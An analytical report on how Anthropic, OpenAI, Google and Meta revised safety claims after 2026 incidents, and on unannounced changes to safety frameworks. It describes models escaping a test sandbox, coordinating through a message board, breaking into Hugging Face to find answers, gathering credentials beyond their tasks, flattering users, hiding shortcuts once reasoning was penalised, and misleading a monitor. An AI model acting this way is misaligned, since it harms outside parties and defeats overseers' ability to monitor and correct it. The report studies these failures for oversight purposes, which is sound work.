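Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. In these claims, misalignment can be known or unknown to the company, and it can be pervasive (present in most situations) or context-dependent (present only in some). Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

| Claim in the August report | How the incidents bear on it |
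|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Indirectly. Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled a monitor, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its own four incidents |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Directly. Anthropic later said it had already known of both alignment problems |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Weakly. The models misbehaved in pursuit of the task they had been given |
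| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Directly. The models misbehaved in a situation that Anthropic's audits had never covered |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Directly. One safeguard would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, while others would have stopped it |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Indirectly, because the same monitoring matters here |
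| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Partly. Anthropic's security work had overlooked tests run in other companies' environments |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Not at all, since nobody had engineered the behaviour |

Claims 1, 3 and 4 depend most on tests that found nothing. On 9 September, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

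Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the new ones each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment and its examination of the training it actually used each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". From all four together, Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

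The step up in confidence is sound if the arguments are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 20% before this evidence, each "unlikely" argument cuts the odds to a quarter, and each "somewhat unlikely" one cuts them in half. The four arguments together divide the odds by 64, leaving a chance of about 0.4%. But Anthropic also used alignment audits to judge its earlier models, so a blind spot in the audits could undermine both "unlikely" arguments. If those two count as one, the odds are divided by only 16 and the chance is about 1.5%, nearly four times as high.

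Claims 5 and 6 depend on safeguards, some of which Anthropic tested against the incidents. One was the offline monitoring described in the August report, in which another model reviews transcripts afterward. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had mistaken the environment for a simulation, and its written reasoning led the monitor to make the same mistake, though Mythos 5 showed no sign of trying to deceive it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the commands and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

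Other safeguards did better. The cyber filters on Anthropic's generally released models would have blocked all three of the July incidents. A separate filter for autonomous coding would have stopped two of them, but it would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so catching those same incidents is weak evidence of how they would handle a different kind of failure.

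Besides the doubt about covert capabilities, the August report lists three limitations: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness may be more common than the company thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The last closely matches what happened in July. METR examined this part of the report in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

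### Had earlier system cards already given the warning?

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had "described" both motivated reasoning and recklessness "in previous system cards". This is true in the sense that the cards contained examples, but each example gives only a lower bound on such behavior. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to a computer's processes.

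The remark can be taken as reassurance, since the company had not met an entirely new kind of failure. But it doesn't explain why the examples had not led Anthropic to expect something worse. Anthropic partly explains this in its September assessment. Although it had recorded the warning, it had not been tracking biased reasoning (its later name for motivated reasoning) closely or measuring it across training runs until it analysed the incidents.

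Anthropic gave the problem little weight when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one on tasks designed to teach the model limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and the other without them. The company chose the version without these tasks, which staff found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

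Anthropic made an ordinary error in reading a test. The alignment evaluations didn't show a clear difference between the two versions, so Anthropic chose the more convenient one, but the evaluations didn't measure biased reasoning well. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

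The earlier examples' effect on the overall risk rating is less clear. The February rating of "very low" could not reflect the Mythos Preview card because that model was still in training. The rating rose only in August, after both the cards and the incidents, so the timing doesn't show whether the cards contributed. In September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known problems could be, which suggests that the earlier examples alone had not persuaded it of that severity.

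### An honest update, a retreat or a routine revision?

The new explanation of the incidents looks like an honest update. Anthropic gave up the account that suited it best, explained what evidence had changed its mind, and volunteered that its audits, a monitor and a training decision had all fallen short. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. AISI reached a similar view of the model's reasoning from a different incident, although the two organisations shared and discussed their findings. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits the company for disclosing alarming information in its August report when it did not have to, provided that it is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

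Most of Anthropic's other claims became more specific, and the September assessment contains many figures that a critic can use. This would be surprising if Anthropic had moved from "very low" to "low" only because the weaker claim is easier to defend after the next incident. Some reassurances stayed broad, including the statement that these behaviours are "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

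Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt that statement. In simulated software, data and infrastructure work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was not unique to cybersecurity. The tasks were impossible without testing that boundary, so 59% is not the rate to expect in everyday work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

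Routine revision could explain much of the change in the rating. Anthropic writes these reports on a schedule, and the August one changed two capability thresholds. It also covered stronger models than February's, which could have raised the rating even without an incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security specialists, reports that two of four risk ratings rose, neither above "low".

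The other rating that rose was for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The schedule may have been routine, but Anthropic had an unusual reason for this change. It had discovered that the blocking filters it introduced as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

The incidents and the stronger models were both reasons to give misalignment a higher rating, but Anthropic reported a single result. It could separate their effects by publishing the rating it would have given the same models without the incidents.

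## Did OpenAI, Google and Meta change their claims after failures?

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed its claims about containing and monitoring them much more than its claims about what they could do. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, but their statements from before and after are harder to compare because few concern the same risk.

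### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests had given little warning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

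The user trial would probably have gone well even if the model was bad for people. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and it judged its trials by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so good results on its other tests were not evidence about whether the model was sycophantic.

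Until then, the safety tests that could stop a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tested for deception and confident falsehoods mainly to track its progress. It now promised to block launches over faults like these, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to publish known limitations with each update.

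OpenAI wrote that "our evals won't catch everything", but it applied this lesson mainly to subtle or new problems, such as changes in tone. It told readers that it had "extensive evaluation and testing in place before launch" for the severe risks it already knew about, and its next major failure happened during one of those tests.

### What OpenAI claimed in July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two larger models, Sol and Terra, were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. OpenAI therefore placed them below Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold.

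To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers, for days at a time. Sol found credible weaknesses and built parts of attacks but never produced a complete one. OpenAI said this was because Sol was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. Critics can test that reasoning, which makes it better than an unexplained low score. OpenAI had been more guarded in an earlier preview, writing that Sol had not produced a full attack "under the conditions tested", and that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

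While OpenAI was publishing these results, its models were breaking out of another cybersecurity test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They later took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol. Copies of Sol also repeated one of the attacks and moved some private test data into a public dataset.

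The break-in doesn't prove that the GPT-5.6 card was wrong, because Sol was not the main attacker and repeating an attack is easier than inventing one. But OpenAI found that sharing discoveries across separate test runs had made the agents far more capable than any of them would have been alone. Scores from agents working separately would understate what such a group can do. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it acknowledged the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

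OpenAI's description of the test environment changed more clearly, from calling it isolated to stating what the controls were meant to do. In the July disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", although the same post explained how the models had got out. On 26 August, it wrote that it had "tested and validated this sandbox", but that the agents had combined previously unknown flaws to escape. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a later OpenAI policy paper, referred only to "controls intended to isolate them".

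When testers can't break out of a sandbox, the result is like a low score on a capability test, because they can try only the attacks they think of. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to inability arguments also applies, since a model may be better than any tester at finding a way out.

OpenAI also revised its account of what the agents were doing. On 21 July, it wrote that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. This was partly right, since many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking for days because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. But after studying the agents' written reasoning, OpenAI reported in August that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. Others recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in.

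OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the disclosure, described earlier failures by a model built for long tasks. In one, the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to post its work on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It conceded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but reported that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since then.

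Fortune (2026) reported that the long-task model was the one that attacked Hugging Face, which would make that reassurance badly mistaken. OpenAI doesn't identify the two as the same model in its posts, and the dates it gives leave room for doubt. It announced the long-task model's best-known result, a mathematical one, in May, and began the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attacker in May and June. If they were different models, the reassurance could have been true of the long-task model while the other was doing what it ruled out.

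### A warning that did not reach the right people

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before the security alert that led OpenAI to discover the full extent of the activity. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents getting unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access.

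OpenAI therefore had evidence, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its sandbox leaked. The people who decided to restart the tests in 2026 did not receive that warning, whereas those who decided to release GPT-4o had known its testers were uneasy and overruled them. More testing would not have fixed this communication failure. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

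### System cards before and after

OpenAI edited the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August to add a new kind of test for prompt injection. It left the introduction unchanged from the 9 July original, including the claim about attacks on hardened targets. Later in August, OpenAI published a card for updated versions of Sol and of Luna, the smallest model in the family. For GPT-6.2, released in November, the table uses passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card.

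| | GPT-5.6, July | GPT-5.6 update, August | GPT-6.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | High | High | Critical |
| AI self-improvement rating | Below High | Below High | High for Astra, below High for Sol |
| Safeguards | "our most robust yet" | The same as in July | "our strongest safeguards yet" |

The August card is the best evidence of whether the incident changed OpenAI's claims, because it covers the same family of models. Its ratings and safeguards were unchanged. This is defensible, since a different model had led the attack and the released versions of Sol had protections that the test versions lacked. The higher ratings in November were for stronger models, so the incident doesn't explain them.

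The phrases "our most robust yet" and "our strongest safeguards yet" compare a lab's safeguards with its earlier ones, so both can be true even if the safeguards are still too weak.

In the July card, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". In one case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI's monitor had not flagged any of Sol's actions as part of a broader misaligned plan.

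Those low rates came from simulations of ordinary coding work at OpenAI and from monitoring of actual use there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a very different situation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of these may be impossible to solve. If all of them are, the highest possible score is 78%, and the missing 22% does not reflect a limit on a model's ability. Tasks like these can make a test misleading about capability and make a model more likely to cheat.

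OpenAI's framework has thresholds for three kinds of ability but none for misalignment, so OpenAI had no equivalent of the overall risk rating that Anthropic raised in August. Readers have to infer any change in OpenAI's view from the descriptions of behaviour and safeguards.

### Two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", whereas its earlier commitments had focused on testing before release. It did not say how much evidence it would need to restart the largest run.

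OpenAI was more precise about monitoring. It now required automated systems to check all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as a precautionary designation does, and is a bigger change than adding another set of tests would have been.

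In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Lehane added that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". However, the GPT-4o release showed that good results on the wrong tests can also produce confidence.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and testing of its most capable models, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November. In August, OpenAI had said that it designed its new network controls so that a single compromised system would not by itself give a model internet access. The September event doesn't prove that those controls failed, because the claim was about their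 design and OpenAI was still moving some work to them, but it does show that OpenAI could not yet keep every research model offline.

By November, OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access. This is a more convincing response than retesting the old setup, because it removes the connection a model could misuse.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Poor test results did stop one release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

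This is the opposite of the GPT-4o decision, in which OpenAI put users' approval above its testers' doubts. It is also the best use of behaviour tests. If a model deceives testers, it can deceive people, and the lab can conclude this without assuming anything about the quality of its tests. If GPT-6.1 had passed, OpenAI would have needed to show that the tests could have caught a deceptive model.

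Labs publish system cards for models they release, so readers usually learn about passing scores. A failing score would show more clearly where the lab sets its standard. Readers can't tell from "fell short" whether GPT-6.1 narrowly missed the standard or was far below it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. When a lab rejects one model and then releases the next one that passes, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks. If a deceptive model has a 20% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of two such models passes is 36%, and with five models it is 67%, assuming the results are independent. The problem is smaller if the lab finds and fixes the cause of the first failure, and larger if further training mainly teaches the model to pass. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder to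 rule out that training mainly taught the model to pass.

### Safety cases after a failure of assurance

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI described as comprehensive, evidence-based "arguments about risk".

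OpenAI's description is looser than the usual definition of a safety case, because an argument about risk doesn't have to conclude that the system is safe enough. But OpenAI would require the argument earlier, before training continues. The July agents did their damage inside a research programme, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late.

Two months after its models escaped from a sandbox that it had tested and validated, OpenAI called safety cases, which are full arguments for safety, an "aspirational north star". This is an admission that it doesn't yet have them. Aiming for them can still be a sensible response to the escape, because a developer has to write down its assumptions in a safety case. A reviewer would probably question the assumption that a sandbox has no serious undiscovered flaws. But a safety case built mainly on tests that found nothing would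 be better organised than the old claims and have the same weakness.

OpenAI's posts from July to November describe several kinds of evidence that could go into such a document.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of past failures with new safeguards in place | The safeguards catch behaviour that has really occurred | The next failure may look different |
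| Continual attacks on the sandbox by OpenAI's strongest models | A way out, if the models find one | If they find none, this is another test that found nothing |
| The time it takes to stop a job | Staff can halt a model once they know it is misbehaving | They may not notice the misbehaviour |
| Training without internet access | Models in training have lost one route to outside systems | Models may find another route, or escape during other work |

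Replays are the strongest addition because the tester knows there is something to find. Before OpenAI restored access to the long-task model, it replayed a small set of the model's failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. The actual harm was low, but the timeout didn't make the command any less reckless.

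OpenAI also ran its monitors on records of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so, as with Anthropic's new monitors, the result is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

In another test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during the same cybersecurity evaluation. This is a large improvement, but its importance depends on the starting rate. If the model attacked in 50% of runs without the software and instructions, it could still attack in almost 0.5% of runs with them, or nearly five in every 1,000.

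The November post added that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can measure this directly, which makes it a good claim for a safety case. But in July the agents went on for weeks before the right people understood what was happening, so halting was not the main problem. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, a job now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision but still depends on detection.

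The November post also introduced one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. Outsiders have examined these changes less than the incident itself. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, but their work did not cover the company's investigation process or planned fixes.

### Google and Meta

In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A month later, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed one too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

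Google's earlier claims were mostly about other dangers. In 2025, it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness to reach Google's threshold for undermining human control. The incidents don't contradict that claim, because a model doesn't need either skill to break into the wrong company during a badly contained test. But they show that a model can cause trouble without crossing the threshold.

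In one training run described in Dragan and Popa's October account of Gemini 4 Argon, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the open ones would have seen a large improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

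Google didn't have to publish a result that casts doubt on one of its own measures, so doing so is good evidence of candour. But the result concerns a different problem from the break-ins, so it does little to show that they changed Google's claims. The October safety report was also much longer than Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. However, critics had been asking for more detail well before September, and Gemini 4 Argon is a stronger model, so the extra length may not be a response to the break-ins.

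The comparison is even weaker for Meta because it made no earlier claim about whether it could contain a model during a test, so the August confirmation can't be compared with one. Its statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 was about people misusing the model, and it released no results from its biological and cyber tests of Llama 4.

### How much can a handful of failures show?

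In the GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases, OpenAI's test results looked good partly because the tests did not cover what went wrong. Both times, some staff had noticed a problem and the company went ahead anyway. After each failure, it added tests and rules based on what had gone wrong. These should make a repeat less likely, but they protect much less against new kinds of failure.

OpenAI revised its claims most where events had directly contradicted them. It could hardly continue to call the sandbox highly isolated, but it kept its rating of GPT-5.6 as below Critical because another model had led the attack. Google and Meta have made too few statements to test whether they follow the same pattern.

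These cases can't show how often safety tests miss something, because nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered or unpublished. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents, and a lab that searches less may find fewer and look safer.

The causes are hard to separate too. When OpenAI explained its August pause, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, so it might have paused even without the break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra is also a single case, and OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months, so it doesn't show whether poor results would still stop a release if the next model were a year away.

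## Can readers see when a claim or its standard changes, and does the law require it?

Readers can usually see that a lab has issued a new version of its safety framework, but they often can't tell from the lab's summary which commitments changed. If a lab reports test results "below the threshold" twice but moved the threshold in between, the second result doesn't confirm the first.

### How often do labs leave changes out of their summaries?

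In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of these developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may".

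Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone didn't count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

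Meta's framework once ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but the new version allows it with sufficient safeguards. Meta listed that change, so Zhu coded it as announced. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and described this as "Adjusting the update cadence". The announcement is partial because readers learn that the schedule changed but not that the discussions became less frequent. OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause and did not mention the change in any of its twelve changelog items. Zhu calls such a change silent, a term that implies nothing about motive.

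The strict silent revision rate counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't. Suppose a lab makes ten material changes, announces four, partially announces three and leaves three unannounced. The strict rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If the coder counts one of the unannounced changes as three separate commitments, there are twelve changes, and the rates rise to 67% and 42%.

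Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict rule and 30% under the lenient one. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
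| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

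xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left them out of the rates. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would be about 71% and 43%. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including those would lower the rates.

A long explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but under the strict rule it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The share of changes left unmentioned was more closely related to the number of separate items in an account than to its length, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

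Redlines show changes more reliably than written summaries do. Anthropic described version 3.1 of its policy as a minor update that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu found five material changes in it, four that weakened a commitment and one that added a new commitment. The redline showed all five, but in the two written summaries published with it, Anthropic left out one change and mentioned another without saying whether it weakened or strengthened the policy. Even with a redline, readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

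### Do labs hide the changes that weaken their commitments?

Of the 306 material changes labs made to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Labs also added 173 new commitments. When those are included, these three kinds of change make up just under half of all material changes.

Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research, for example, once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 rates. The newer version drops both the number and the dates, and Google told readers only that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A later verdict that a model is below this threshold is harder to check, because readers no longer know what rate of progress would cross it.

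The gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears under the lenient rule, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Labs were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether. But they more often mentioned the subject without making the change clear when the change was a weakening.

That finding depends on distinguishing announced changes from partially announced ones, where the coding was least reliable. A system of Anthropic's Claude models coded the changes first, and Zhu, the study's only author, decided the doubtful cases. Every later check also used Claude models, and no other human coded the changes. When two more Claude models coded a sample, their chance-corrected agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed cases had already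 cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Independent human coding would make the results more reliable and avoid having Anthropic's models judge Anthropic alongside its competitors.

Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The study also excludes system cards, and it measures changes to the rules labs set for themselves, not changes in what they claim their tests show.

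### A caveat that reportedly disappeared

No equivalent count exists for test claims, only individual cases. In one case, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's review, Anthropic reported scores below the threshold on the biology test LAB-Bench in its Claude 4 card, but did not repeat the warning from its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that the test could no longer rule out danger.

If so, someone who read only the newer card would take the score as evidence of safety, while someone who had read both cards would know that Anthropic had already decided the test couldn't provide such evidence. Anthropic may have included the score for continuity and given it no weight. The omission mattered little for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic didn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but it mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below the threshold.

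The change log in the Claude 4 card covers edits to that card only, so it would not have shown readers that a caveat in the previous model's card was missing from this one. In July 2025, Anthropic added a footnote and fixed formatting errors. In September, it corrected the figures for a coding test, four weeks after publishing the right ones in another document. The log is useful to anyone who had cited the old figures. OpenAI's August revision of the GPT-5.6 card, which added a prompt injection test, was also a change within a single card.

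Safety frameworks are easier to follow from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a changelog that goes back to 2023 and often includes reasons for the changes. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic explained that it had dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. It used informal estimates instead because, it said, the science of evaluations was not "mature enough" to support a precise figure. This made the policy less strict, but readers can see what Anthropic dropped and dispute the reason. The entry for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite, is only two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post.

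### Anthropic moves two thresholds

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic applied new versions of two thresholds, one for AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. It announced both changes, but neither new verdict is directly comparable with the old one.

The AI research threshold has changed several times since early 2025:

| Policy version | What would cross the threshold |
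|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | At the lower of two levels, fully automating entry-level AI research; at the higher, dramatically speeding up the growth of AI systems |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clarification that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that probably owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

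Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold only if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some scale of ability, progress without AI would now be 5 points a year, and AI tools raise it to 11. AI has more than doubled the rate of progress, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold, which is 20 points a year, twice the fastest past rate.

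Anthropic made this change after people asked how the policy would treat such a case. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That reasoning is sensible, but the new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which the August report assessed the company's models.

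On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the old, lower threshold, which concerned entry-level research. In August it determined that its models couldn't replace its entire research staff. A model that can't replace the whole staff might still be able to do entry-level research, so the August finding doesn't show whether Anthropic's models would still fall below the February threshold. Mowshowitz reads the report as evidence that substantial numbers of engineers think AI could fully replace junior employees within several months, which suggests that the old threshold was at least close.

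Readers can still compare test scores after a lab changes a threshold, provided the test stays the same. One of Anthropic's internal tests measures how often a model can diagnose research problems that staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Readers can track how far scores are from that figure from one report to the next, even if Anthropic rewords the threshold.

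The change to the novel weapons threshold matters more for the verdict. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, The Next Web reported. Since version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons to meet the threshold. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

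Suppose a model cuts a design project from two years to six months, but the team still needs such a specialist. The model significantly helps the team without replacing the specialist, so it would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic's own models may be an example. According to The Next Web, Anthropic stated in August that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that possibility would have made it hard to rule out that the models had crossed the threshold.

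Anthropic explained the revision in half a sentence of the changelog, saying it was "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents. MCNAIR's independent assessment of a later Claude model dates that card to 28 May, two days after the change.

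The new threshold is clearer in some ways. Anthropic now specifies the kind of team, the expertise it lacks and the scale of harm, which must be at least as bad as COVID-19. It also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, which keeps the standard from slipping as people get used to stronger models. But a clearer threshold can also be harder to reach, and the word "clarification" doesn't cover that change.

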